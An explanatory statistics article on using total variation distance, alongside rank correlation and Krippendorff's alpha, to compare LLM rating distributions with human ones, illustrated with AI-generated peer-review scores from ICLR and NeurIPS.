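# Comparing the distribution of LLM ratings with the distribution of human ratings using total variation distance

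## Rating distributions and total variation distance

People often rate things on scales with a few fixed categories. A conference reviewer scores a paper from 1 to 10, and a survey respondent picks one of five degrees of agreement. Researchers now ask large language models (LLMs) for the same kinds of ratings, sometimes in place of people, and want to know how close the model's ratings come to human ones. One way to find out is to compare their rating distributions, meaning the share of ratings that falls in each category. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two such distributions are with a number between 0 and 1.

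The simplest comparison is between average scores, but averages can hide most of the difference. Suppose that people and a model rate the same texts on a five-point scale, with these results:

| Category | People (%) | Model (%) | Model minus people (points) | Smaller share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | +40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
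| 5 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The human and model ratings both average exactly 3, but the model gives a 3 twice as often as people do. It also never gives a 1 or a 5, which together make up a fifth of the human ratings.

These numbers are invented, but two studies found a similar pattern. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how LLM scores depend on the rating scale, models put 44 to 67 percent of texts in the middle category for political leaning, depending on the scale, compared with 19 percent in the human labels. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that human answers in operations-management experiments spread over a wide range, while answers from LLM-simulated participants cluster on a few values.

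That paper also splits the mismatch into a gap between means and a gap between standard deviations. The second gap would reveal the narrowing in the example above, where the standard deviation is about 1.10 for people and 0.45 for the model. But different distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation. A second model that gives 15 percent 1s, 70 percent 3s and 15 percent 5s would match the human mean and standard deviation exactly, yet it would never give a 2 or a 4, which together make up 40 percent of the human ratings.

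### The definition and its other readings

TVD works from the shares themselves. Let $p_k$ be the share of human ratings in category $k$ and $q_k$ the model's share. Then

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k-p_k|$$

The per-category difference is the signed quantity inside the absolute value bars. In the example, the differences are −10, −10, +40, −10 and −10 points. Their absolute values add up to 80 points (the summed absolute deviation), and half of that gives a TVD of 0.40. The second model also has a TVD of 0.40, from differences of +5, −20, +30, −20 and +5 points. Two models can therefore have the same TVD but differ from people in different ways, so the signed differences are needed to see how each one differs.

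*PRAIB* (2026) is a benchmark that compares LLM-written peer reviews with human reviews from the OpenReview platform, where reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Human reviewers average about 3.61, and GPT-5 averages about 3.73 under one of the benchmark's prompts. The averages are close, but GPT-5 gives only 3s (27 percent) and 4s (73 percent), while 12 percent of human ratings are 5s and nearly 9 percent are 1s or 2s. The TVD between the two distributions is about 0.27.

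This formula for total variation distance has several equivalent forms. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) lists three equivalent formulas, and *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) proves two further equivalences.

Total variation distance can also be calculated as the sum of the positive differences alone. Each distribution adds up to 100 percent, so if the model's share is too high in some categories, it must be too low by the same total in others. Here the excess is 40 points in category 3, and the shortfall is 10 points in each of the other four. The summed absolute deviation counts both the excess and the shortfall, so the formula halves it.

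The excess is also the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Taking 40 points out of the model's middle category and adding 10 to each of the others gives the human distribution. Valiant and Wootters express this through pairs, an idea known as coupling. If 100 human ratings are paired with 100 model ratings so that as many pairs as possible agree, 60 pairs agree (forty 3s, ten 2s and ten 4s) and 40 disagree. Valiant and Wootters use the example of a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The TVD is 0.1, and the two tosses can be linked so that they differ only one time in ten.

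Those sixty pairs make up the overlap of 0.60, which is the sum of the smaller share in each category (the last column of the table). One minus the overlap is again 0.40.

TVD is also the largest gap between the model's and people's probabilities for any set of categories. A score of 3 has probability 0.80 for the model and 0.40 for people, a gap of 0.40. For a score of 4 or 5, the gap is 0.20. The gap is largest for the set of all categories that the model uses more often than people do, because removing one of these or adding any other cannot widen it. Any gap that a paper reports is therefore a lower bound on the TVD. For the political-leaning scores, the gap in the middle category alone means that the TVD is at least 0.25 on the scale where models used that category least and at least 0.48 on the scale where they used it most.

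TVD is the same whichever distribution comes first. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical and 1 only if they have no category in common. The lecture slides *STATS217 Lecture17* prove that it also satisfies the triangle inequality, so a model's distance from people is at most its distance from a second model plus the second model's distance from people. Merging categories can lower TVD but never raise it. If categories 2, 3 and 4 in the example are merged, the human ratings split 10/80/10 and the model's split 0/100/0, and TVD drops to 0.20. TVD on a coarse scale is therefore not directly comparable with TVD on a fine scale.

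A small TVD limits how far the averages can differ. The slides derive a bound on the difference between expected values, which on a 1-to-5 scale is four times the TVD. With a TVD of 0.40, the averages could differ by up to 1.6 points, but in the example they are equal. Close averages are therefore little evidence that the distributions are close.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) uses TVD to measure differences between LLMs, partly because of bounds of this kind and partly because TVD has a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative that averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, has no upper limit. With the human distribution as the reference, it is infinite in the example because people give some 1s and 5s and the model gives none. Adding small artificial counts to the empty categories makes it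 finite, but the result then depends on how large those counts are.

TVD does not account for the order of the categories, so a shift of 10 percentage points to the neighbouring category counts as much as the same shift to the far end of the scale. Researchers use other distances when order matters. Sampling noise can also produce a TVD somewhat above 0, because two finite samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly.

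### Guessing the source of a rating

TVD also measures how well an observer can guess whether a rating came from a person or the model. Suppose the two sources are equally likely, and the observer knows both distributions but sees only the rating. The best strategy is to name whichever source gives that rating more often. In the example, this means answering "model" for a 3 and "person" for anything else. This strategy is right for 80 percent of the model's ratings and 60 percent of the human ratings, or 70 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing.

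In general, the best possible success rate at guessing whether a rating came from the model or a human is (1 + TVD)/2. Balakrishnan (2019) proves this as Le Cam's lemma in *Intermediate Statistics*. Any strategy amounts to choosing a set of ratings for which to answer "model". Its success rate is one half plus half the difference between the model's and the humans' probabilities of giving a rating in that set, and the largest such difference is the TVD.

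Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) based a measure of machine-written text on this result in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. Their ideal score is twice the error rate of the best possible discriminator. This equals one minus the TVD, so it would be 0.60 in the rating example. They wanted an ideal discriminator because a human one, looking at one sentence at a time, cannot notice what a model never writes. Likewise, a single 3 from the model looks like a human rating, and only someone who knows both distributions can tell that the model never gives the 1s and 5s that humans do.

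An observer can identify the source of ratings more accurately from several independent ratings than from one. In the example, the success rate rises from 70 percent with one rating to 82 percent with three and 89 percent with five. A moderate TVD can therefore make a batch of ratings fairly easy to attribute to the LLM or to humans.

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to tell LLM judgments from human ones. On one of their datasets, HelpSteer3, which contains comparisons of two responses on a scale from −3 to 3, the detector's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at best 100) rose from 63.9 with one judgment to 85.0 with sixteen. When they merged the three degrees of preference on each side into one, F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7, which fits the fact that merging categories can reduce TVD but never increase it. The detector uses features of the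 judged texts, such as length and style, as well as the scores, so its F1 score does not estimate the TVD between LLM and human scores. In their theoretical model, detectability depends on the number of judgments multiplied by the square of the TVD, so if the TVD is halved, equal detectability requires four times as many judgments.

### The factor of one half

Some papers define total variation distance as half the sum of absolute differences, while others use the full sum. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, use the halved form and note that some authors define the distance as twice as large. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which compares the labels that models and people gave to speeches, also uses the halved form. *PRAIB* uses the full sum and reports a distance of 126.4 percentage points between the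 review scores of one model, DeepSeek, and the human scores, whereas a halved distance cannot exceed 100 points. Halving that figure gives the TVD as defined here, 63.2 points or about 0.63.

Hashimoto and colleagues write total variation distance without the factor of 1/2 in a footnote and with it in a proof in the same paper's appendix.

Omitting the factor of one half does little harm within one study, since it doubles every distance and leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. It causes errors when someone compares figures from different papers or puts an unhalved figure into the formula for the observer's success rate. In the example, using 0.80 instead of 0.40 would suggest a success rate of 90 percent instead of 70. A reported distance above 1, or above 100 percentage points, must be unhalved. A smaller distance could be halved or unhalved, and readers can tell which only from the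 formula or the underlying shares.

### Pooled and item-level comparison

The examples so far compare pooled distributions, which combine the ratings of all items and so don't show which item got which rating. An item-level distribution covers the ratings of a single item, such as one paper or one survey question. Item-level comparisons compute a TVD for each item and average the results. This requires more data, because many people have to rate each item and the model has to supply either repeated ratings or a probability for each category.

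*StereoTales* (2026), in which people and LLMs rated the harmfulness of the same 1,580 associations, shows how the comparison between human and LLM ratings changes with the level of analysis. It reports the pooled ratings, the mean rating of each association, and how much raters disagreed about each one. The mean ratings varied more across associations for LLMs (a standard deviation of 0.76) than for people (0.59). Pooled ratings alone cannot establish this difference, because their spread combines differences between associations with disagreement between raters.

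The pooled distance never exceeds the average item-level distance. Let $d_{ik}$ be the model's share minus the human share in category $k$ for item $i$, with $n$ items in all. The pooled difference in a category is the mean of the item differences, and the absolute value of a mean is never larger than the mean of the absolute values. Summing over the categories and halving gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_{ik}\right|\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|d_{ik}|$$

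with the pooled distance on the left and the average item-level distance on the right. They are equal only if, in each category, no two items have differences of opposite sign. Otherwise the errors partly cancel in the pool.

Differences between human and model ratings on individual papers can cancel completely when the ratings are pooled. Suppose every human reviewer gives paper A a 1 and paper B a 5, while the model gives A a 5 and B a 1, which is as far from the human ratings as the scale allows. Both pooled distributions are half 1s and half 5s, so the pooled distance is 0. But on each paper the two distributions have no category in common, so the item-level average is 1.

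The inequality holds only if each item has the same weight in both pools, and this condition often fails in real data. Suppose people and the model all give paper A a 1 and paper B a 5, but A has three human ratings and B has only one, while the model rates each paper once. The human pool is then 75 percent 1s and the model's pool is 50 percent 1s, so the pooled distance is 0.25 although the item-level distance is 0. Averaging within each item before pooling avoids the problem.

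A survey experiment gives a less artificial case of a perfect pooled match. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, asked LLMs to reproduce the answers of Korean consumers who, in 2010, had chosen among three brands of instant noodles under 12 different promotions. They compared the LLMs with a "marginal baseline", which predicts the pooled human distribution under every promotion. The baseline's pooled distance from people is therefore 0 if each promotion counts equally, and its correlation with the way choices vary between promotions is also 0. For a given promotion, its share for each brand is off by 18 percentage points on average, which gives an average TVD of 0.27 over the three brands. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was off by 5.5 points, or an average TVD of about 0.08, so its predictions captured some of the differences between promotions, which the baseline ignores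 by design. On the number of packets bought, however, the baseline was closer to the human distributions than any model.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also finds that models predict the answers of groups better than those of individuals. When prompted for a full distribution of answers to questions from the General Social Survey, models came very close to the human distribution. When predicting a particular respondent's answers, they at best matched simple statistical baselines and usually did worse.

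Rank correlation, usually Spearman's coefficient, measures how similarly two raters order the items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The item-level TVD is 1 both for the two swapped papers and for a model that scores every paper exactly one point above the rating that all the humans gave it, but the rank correlation is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Studies such as *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) therefore report rank correlation alongside distances between distributions.

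A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In the standard example, which Kalai and Vempala repeat, it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain. They add that a forecaster who gives the annual average every day is also calibrated, but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

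## AI-written conference reviews: comparing scores category by category

Conference peer review suits this comparison because several people score each paper and many of the scores are public. *PRAIB* uses papers from two large machine-learning conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It includes 100 papers per conference for each year from 2021 to 2025, balanced between accepted and rejected ones. Five language models reviewed all 1,000 papers with two different prompts, and one of them also used a third, which produced 11,000 reviews. *PRAIB* compares these with 3,910 human reviews, about four per paper.

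GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 are general-purpose models. The fifth model, OpenReviewer, is a small one that its developers trained on human conference reviews. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and stronger models have since appeared, so the results may not hold for current ones. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below come from the "extended" prompt, which gave each model the conference's rating labels for that year.

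### Differences in the ratings

The table shows the human rating distribution and each model's difference from it in each category, in percentage points. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them.

| Score | Human share (%) | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-5 | OpenReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +13.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
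| 3 | 13.5 | −12.7 | −10.2 | −13.3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 10.9 | −9.6 | −6.3 | −1.7 | +1.2 | −3.1 |
| 5 | 23.8 | −17.2 | −15.1 | −22.2 | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 28.4 | −22.8 | −10.8 | +8.3 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| 7 | 10.6 | +1.6 | +8.8 | +22.6 | +4.5 | +1.2 |
| 8 | 10.5 | +48.1 | +33.1 | +8.7 | −1.8 | +2.0 |
| 9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| TVD | | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
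| Average score | 5.40 | 6.58 | 6.82 | 6.51 | 5.47 | 5.51 |

The TVD is the sum of the positive entries in a column. DeepSeek's are 13.5 points at score 2, 1.6 at score 7 and 48.1 at score 8, which total 63.2 points, or 0.632. Most of the total comes from score 8, which DeepSeek gave in 58.6 percent of its reviews and people gave in 10.5 percent. That difference alone would make the TVD at least 0.48, whatever the other nine rows contained. If a single score were equally likely to come from DeepSeek or a human reviewer, an observer could name the source correctly 82 percent of the time. For OpenReviewer the figure is 53 percent, barely better than guessing.

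OpenReviewer's distance is also close to what sampling noise alone would produce. Two independent samples of 1,000 and 3,910 ratings, both drawn from the human distribution, would have a TVD of about 0.03 on average.

*PRAIB* describes GPT-5 as the closest approximation to the human distribution in one paragraph and OpenReviewer as the closest overall in the next. OpenReviewer is closer when the scores are compared category by category, with a TVD half of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is slightly closer on average score, at 0.07 above the human average compared with 0.11 for OpenReviewer.

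### Reading the signs

Gemma and Qwen have nearly the same TVD, 0.40 and 0.43, and both are too generous, but Gemma's largest excess over the human ratings is at a score of 7 and Qwen's is at 8. This difference matters to anyone who applies a cutoff, because human reviewers gave an 8 or higher in 11 percent of reviews, Gemma in 19 percent and Qwen in 46 percent.

The signed differences show that DeepSeek gave both 8s and 2s more often than people did, which neither its TVD nor its average reveals. It gave a 2 in 14.6 percent of reviews, compared with about 1 percent for people, and its share of ratings from 3 to 6 was 62 percentage points lower than theirs. Its average of 6.58 is almost the same as Gemma's 6.51, but DeepSeek's ratings vary more than people's (a standard deviation of about 2.2, against 1.6) and Gemma's vary less (about 1.1). The abstract of *PRAIB* calls LLM ratings less variable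 than human ones, which is wrong for DeepSeek under this prompt.

The signs also suggest which errors are easy to repair. Much of the error in Gemma's and Qwen's scores is a scale shift, meaning a general tendency to score higher or lower than people, and subtracting about a point would remove a good part of it. The same correction would make DeepSeek's 2s even more extreme. *PRAIB* concludes that scores from these three models would need normalization or distribution matching before they could stand in for human ratings. Matching is difficult for DeepSeek because 59 percent of its reviews share the score 8, and the scores alone provide no basis for deciding which of those papers should get a 5, 6, 7 or 8 in a human-like mix. Splitting them at random would lower the TVD without making any rating more informative.

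### The "two-order-of-magnitude gap"

*PRAIB* ranks the models by the unhalved sum, which is about 127 points for DeepSeek, 87 for Qwen, 79 for Gemma, 21 for GPT-5 and 10 for OpenReviewer. DeepSeek's sum is about 12 times OpenReviewer's, so the gap is roughly one order of magnitude, not the "two-order-of-magnitude gap" the paper reports. Halving the sums would not change this ratio.

Squaring each difference before adding would produce a gap of the stated size, because it gives DeepSeek's 48-point excess far more weight and raises the ratio of the two sums to about 190. But the paper reports no squared differences and uses the phrase to describe absolute differences, so the phrase is most likely a mistake.

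The slip matters a little because the paper uses the gap to argue that training on reviews improves the match with human ratings more than a model's size or general capability does. OpenReviewer's small distance supports the claim that such training helps. GPT-5 counts against the claim that it matters more than size or capability, because GPT-5 is a general-purpose model and its TVD of 0.10 is much nearer to OpenReviewer's than to those of the other three.

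### Several rating scales in one table

The table counts 6s from ICLR and NeurIPS in one row, although a 6 meant different things at the two conferences in 2025. ICLR reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 that year, and a 6 meant that the paper was marginally above the acceptance threshold. NeurIPS moved to a scale of 1 to 6, and under its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), a 6 is the top score, for a "technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact".

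In two sample reviews from *PRAIB*, DeepSeek rated the same NeurIPS paper under both prompts. The shorter "guidelines" prompt always asks for a score from 1 to 10, and DeepSeek gave an 8. Under the extended prompt it gave a 5, which means "accept" on the new six-point scale. Both scores are favourable, but they fall three categories apart because the scales differ.

Under the extended prompt, people and models chose from the same labels, so a change of scale between conferences affects both distributions and does not by itself create a distance between them. But it can hide a distance when the conferences are pooled. Suppose a model's score distribution matches the human one, except that it shifts 20 percentage points from score 5 to score 6 at ICLR 2025, making it too lenient, and 20 from 6 to 5 at NeurIPS 2025, making it too strict. The TVD is 0.20 at each conference, but the pooled TVD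 is 0 if the two have equal weight.

Pooling conference-years can cancel out differences between the model and human rating distributions, just as pooling papers can. Each of the ten conference-years contributes a tenth of the model reviews and between 9 and 11 percent of the human ones. Because these shares are so close, the pooled TVD is approximately a lower bound on the average of the ten separate TVDs. The distances in individual conference-years could therefore be larger than OpenReviewer's pooled TVD of 0.05.

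GPT-5 gave 2s, 4s and 7s more often than human reviewers did, and 3s, 5s and 8s less often. ICLR's 2025 scale includes 3, 5 and 8 but not 2, 4 or 7, so GPT-5 may sometimes have given scores that ICLR reviewers could not give. Alternatively, the whole pattern may come from NeurIPS. The pooled table cannot distinguish these explanations, but a separate table for each conference and year could.

LLM ratings from the guidelines prompt are even harder to compare with the human ratings, because the models used a 10-point scale every year and the human reviewers did not. Part of any distance between the two would come from the difference in scales.

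### How OpenReviewer learned to score

Idahl and Ahmadi (2025), in *OpenReviewer*, describe a tool that gives researchers critical feedback before they submit a paper. They collected 36,000 papers and 141,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, from 2022 onwards. Where they could, they used the earliest version of each paper, because later versions often fix the problems reviewers raised. They removed unusually long and short texts and kept only reviews whose writers had stated high confidence, which left about 79,000 reviews. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these to generate a review from a paper's full text and the conference's review form.

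They then tested it on 400 papers held out of the training data. They converted all scores to a range of 1 to 10. OpenReviewer's average recommendation was 5.4, the same as the human reviewers', while the four general-purpose models they tried averaged between 6.9 and 8.1. Different distributions can have the same average, so this result does not establish Idahl and Ahmadi's claim that OpenReviewer's average "matches the human reviewer distribution exactly". The category shares in *PRAIB* are better evidence, and they show a close match.

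OpenReviewer gave the same score as at least one human reviewer for 55.5 percent of the test papers, compared with 23.8 percent for GPT-4o. But a model can get a high match rate without being able to tell good papers from bad ones. If four reviewers scored independently with the human shares in the table above, a model that always answered 6 would match at least one of them for 74 percent of papers. Real reviewers agree with each other to some extent, which lowers that figure.

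The close match in *PRAIB* may also be partly due to memorization. The papers in *PRAIB* come from the same two conferences as OpenReviewer's training data, and largely from the same years, so the model may have trained on some of the human reviews it is compared against.

Models trained on human reviews are not always meant to match the distribution of human scores. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a reviewer model on ICLR 2024 reviews and measured how far its score for each paper was from the human score. The model's average error was 27 percent smaller than an individual human reviewer's. The model simulates several reviewers and outputs their average score. Averaging reduces error on individual papers but also pulls scores towards the middle, so a model that does well on this test can have a narrower rating distribution than individual people do.

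### Stated confidence

Reviewers at both conferences also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The next table gives the share of reviews at each confidence level under the extended prompt, pooled over both conferences.

| Confidence | Human (%) | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) | OpenReviewer (%) | GPT-5 (%) | DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
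| 3 | 33.2 | 16.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TVD | | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Average | 3.61 | 3.83 | 4.31 | 4.23 | 3.97 | 3.99 |

OpenReviewer and GPT-5, the two models whose ratings were closest to people's, are third and fourth here. So a small TVD on one question doesn't mean the TVD on another will be small, even when both questions are on the same form.

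Gemma and Qwen again have almost equal distances, but their errors differ. The only score Gemma gives more often than people do is 4, and it never gives a 5. Qwen gives more 4s than people do and nearly three times as many 5s.

GPT-5 comes much closer to the human distribution under the guidelines prompt, with a TVD of 0.27 and a nearly human average of 3.73. Its share of 4s is 27 percentage points higher than the human share, while its share of lower scores is 15 points too low and its share of 5s is 12 points too low. The missing 5s offset much of the effect of the missing low scores on the average. *PRAIB* also compares each model's confidence with the median human confidence for the same paper, and GPT-5 is only 0.04 higher than people at ICLR under this prompt. *PRAIB* notes that mean differences cannot reveal the absence of low scores.

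OpenReviewer's high confidence looks like a product of its training data. *PRAIB* describes the model as overconfident despite its training on reviews, but Idahl and Ahmadi had discarded reviews below a threshold of roughly "confident, but not absolutely certain", which is a 4 on this scale, so the model was trained on few or no reviews from less confident reviewers. Among the human ratings of 4 or 5 in the table, 79 percent are 4s and 21 percent are 5s. OpenReviewer gave 77 percent 4s and 23 percent 5s, a TVD of about 0.02. It seems to have closely reproduced the confidence ratings in its training reviews, which were an unrepresentative selection.

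"Overconfident" here means more confident than human reviewers. These data cannot show whether anyone's confidence is calibrated, because there are no correct review scores to compare against and the confidence labels are not probabilities. NeurIPS defines a 5 as knowing the related work very well and having checked the details carefully, while a 3 means the reviewer may not have understood some parts. Humans who chose 3 may have read hurriedly and reported their confidence honestly. The distances show only that models and humans distribute their confidence scores differently.

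### Agreement on individual papers

Both tables compare pooled distributions, so shuffling OpenReviewer's 1,000 ratings among the papers at random would leave its TVD at 0.05. *PRAIB* therefore also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how far raters agree on individual items. It compares the disagreement among raters of the same item with the disagreement that would arise by chance:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

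The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average difference between two ratings picked at random from the ratings of all items. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree no better than chance, and negative if they disagree systematically.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a small example. Two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into category 0 or 1 and disagree on four of them, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Their twenty answers contain fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two answers picked at random from the twenty differ with probability

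$$D_e=\frac{2\times 14\times 6}{20\times 19}\approx 0.442$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on six items out of ten, but two people who both answer 0 most of the time would agree on nearly as many by chance.

With only two categories, a pair of answers either matches or does not. For ordered scales, alpha needs a measure of how different two ratings are. The ordinal version that *PRAIB* uses counts the ratings that lie between two categories $c$ and $k$, plus half of those in $c$ and $k$ themselves:

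$$d(c,k)=\tfrac{1}{2}n_c+\sum_{c<g<k}n_g+\tfrac{1}{2}n_k$$

where $n_g$ is the number of ratings in category $g$. Alpha uses the square of this count, so a disagreement weighs more if it spans a crowded part of the scale. With the pooled human shares from the ratings table, a 5 and a 6 are 26 points apart and an 8 and a 9 are about 5 points apart. After squaring, the first disagreement weighs more than twenty times as much as the second, although both are one step.

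The researchers calculated alpha separately for each year and then averaged the yearly values for each conference, so the change of scales does not distort alpha, though it may distort the pooled table. They calculated alpha first for the human reviewers alone and then with one model added to every panel as an extra member.

| Panel | Alpha, ICLR | Alpha, NeurIPS | Model's rating TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
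| Human reviewers only | 0.34 | 0.24 | |
| With GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| With OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| With Qwen | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| With Gemma | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| With DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

OpenReviewer matches the human rating distribution best, but GPT-5 agrees best with human reviewers about individual papers. Adding GPT-5 raised alpha in eight of the ten conference-years and lowered it by 0.001 in the other two, while adding OpenReviewer lowered alpha in seven. Similarly, Qwen has a larger TVD than Gemma but a higher alpha.

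All of these values are low. *PRAIB* cites 0.667 as the usual threshold for reliable data, and even the human reviewers fall far short of it. GPT-5's lead over the human-only panel means that its scores agree with a typical reviewer's slightly better than a second human reviewer's would, which is a modest standard.

The table understates the differences between models because the human reviewers on each panel stay the same when the model changes. Four people and one model form ten pairs of raters, and six of those pairs contain only people. If every paper had exactly four human reviewers and the expected disagreement stayed constant, alpha for the pairs that include the model would be about 0.38 for GPT-5 and 0.28 for OpenReviewer at ICLR, and about 0.30 and 0.20 at NeurIPS. The gap between the two models would then be about 0.10 instead of 0.04.

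The same breakdown by year offers a weak check on whether OpenReviewer benefited from papers it had trained on. Its training data could not include papers from either conference in 2021 or from NeurIPS in 2025. Adding OpenReviewer lowered alpha by an average of 0.035 in those three conference-years, compared with 0.014 in the seven that the training data cover. A larger drop is expected where OpenReviewer could not have trained on the papers, but with 100 papers in each conference-year, the difference could easily be chance.

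Alpha compares the scores themselves, so a model that scores every paper too high or too low by the same amount gets a lower alpha even if it orders the papers as people do. Some of the low alpha for Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek must therefore come from their generous scoring. GPT-5 and OpenReviewer both have average scores close to the human average, so a general shift in scores cannot explain much of the difference between their alphas. GPT-5 is evidently better than OpenReviewer at giving high scores to the papers that people also score highly.

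## Changing an AI reviewer's instructions: average score and ranking of papers

Suppose human reviewers score four papers 2, 4, 6 and 8. Two models score the same papers as follows:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Pooled TVD | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | | |
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

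Model A gives each score exactly as often as people do, so its pooled TVD is 0, but it ranks the papers in reverse order. Model B ranks the papers as people do, but its TVD is 1 because it never gives a score that people gave. If a conference had room for two of the four papers, using model B would select the two that people rated highest, while using model A would select the two they rated lowest.

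Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank. If no two papers are tied, it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between paper $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of papers. For model A, the squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/60, or −1.

As with OpenReviewer's ratings, shuffling a model's scores among the papers leaves its pooled TVD unchanged. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the four papers. All 24 have a pooled TVD of 0, but their rank correlations with the human ratings range from −1 to 1 and average 0.

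Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. For example, subtracting one point from each of model B's scores would reduce its TVD from 1 to 0 without changing its ranking of the papers. For this reason, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) warns that correlations can be high even when the scores themselves agree poorly.

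New instructions can therefore raise or lower an AI reviewer's average score, change how it ranks papers, or both.

### Ten sets of instructions for one model

Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, tested both effects on 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, each with three to five human reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored every paper from 1 to 10 under ten prompts. The researchers compared each score with the paper's average human score, calculating the mean gap and mean absolute error as well as the rank correlation. The mean gap is the model's score minus the human average, averaged over all papers. The mean absolute error ignores the sign of each gap, so positive and negative gaps cannot cancel.

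Five of the prompts form a series. The baseline contains the paper and a review form, the second prompt adds reviewer guidelines, and the third adds rules on conduct and ethics. The fourth gives the model the role of Area Chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision. This prompt also sets conditions for scores of 6 and above and tells the model to choose the lower of two scores when undecided.

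The fifth prompt includes the usual average for conference ratings, about 5.0 to 5.5, and instructions to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about a point, or by up to two if the paper has noticeable weaknesses. The other five prompts use a slightly different form and vary the reviewer's tone or depth.

| Instructions | Mean gap | Mean absolute error | Papers scored above the human average (%) | Rank correlation |
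|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.460 | 1.577 | 87 | 0.377 |
| + reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.526 | 86 | 0.392 |
| + conduct and ethics | 1.399 | 1.528 | 86 | 0.399 |
| Area Chair | 0.199 | 0.942 | 53 | 0.387 |
| Lower the score | 0.052 | 0.961 | 48 | 0.321 |
| Standard | 1.330 | 1.464 | 85 | 0.423 |
| Constructive | 1.295 | 1.449 | 84 | 0.389 |
| Critical | 0.748 | 1.115 | 70 | 0.403 |
| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.495 | 85 | 0.415 |
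| Quick | 1.359 | 1.490 | 86 | 0.407 |

The Area Chair instructions removed most of the gap in mean score but hardly changed the ranking. With this many papers, the sampling error of each correlation is about 0.01, so the rise from 0.377 to 0.387 could be due to chance.

These instructions had about the same effect as subtracting a constant. The standard deviation of the gaps was 1.157 points under the baseline and 1.153 under the Area Chair prompt, so the gaps moved down without becoming more consistent. If they are roughly normally distributed, subtracting 1.26 points from every baseline score would give a mean absolute error of about 0.94, the same as under the Area Chair prompt. The prompt is more practical, though, because it doesn't require knowing the human average.

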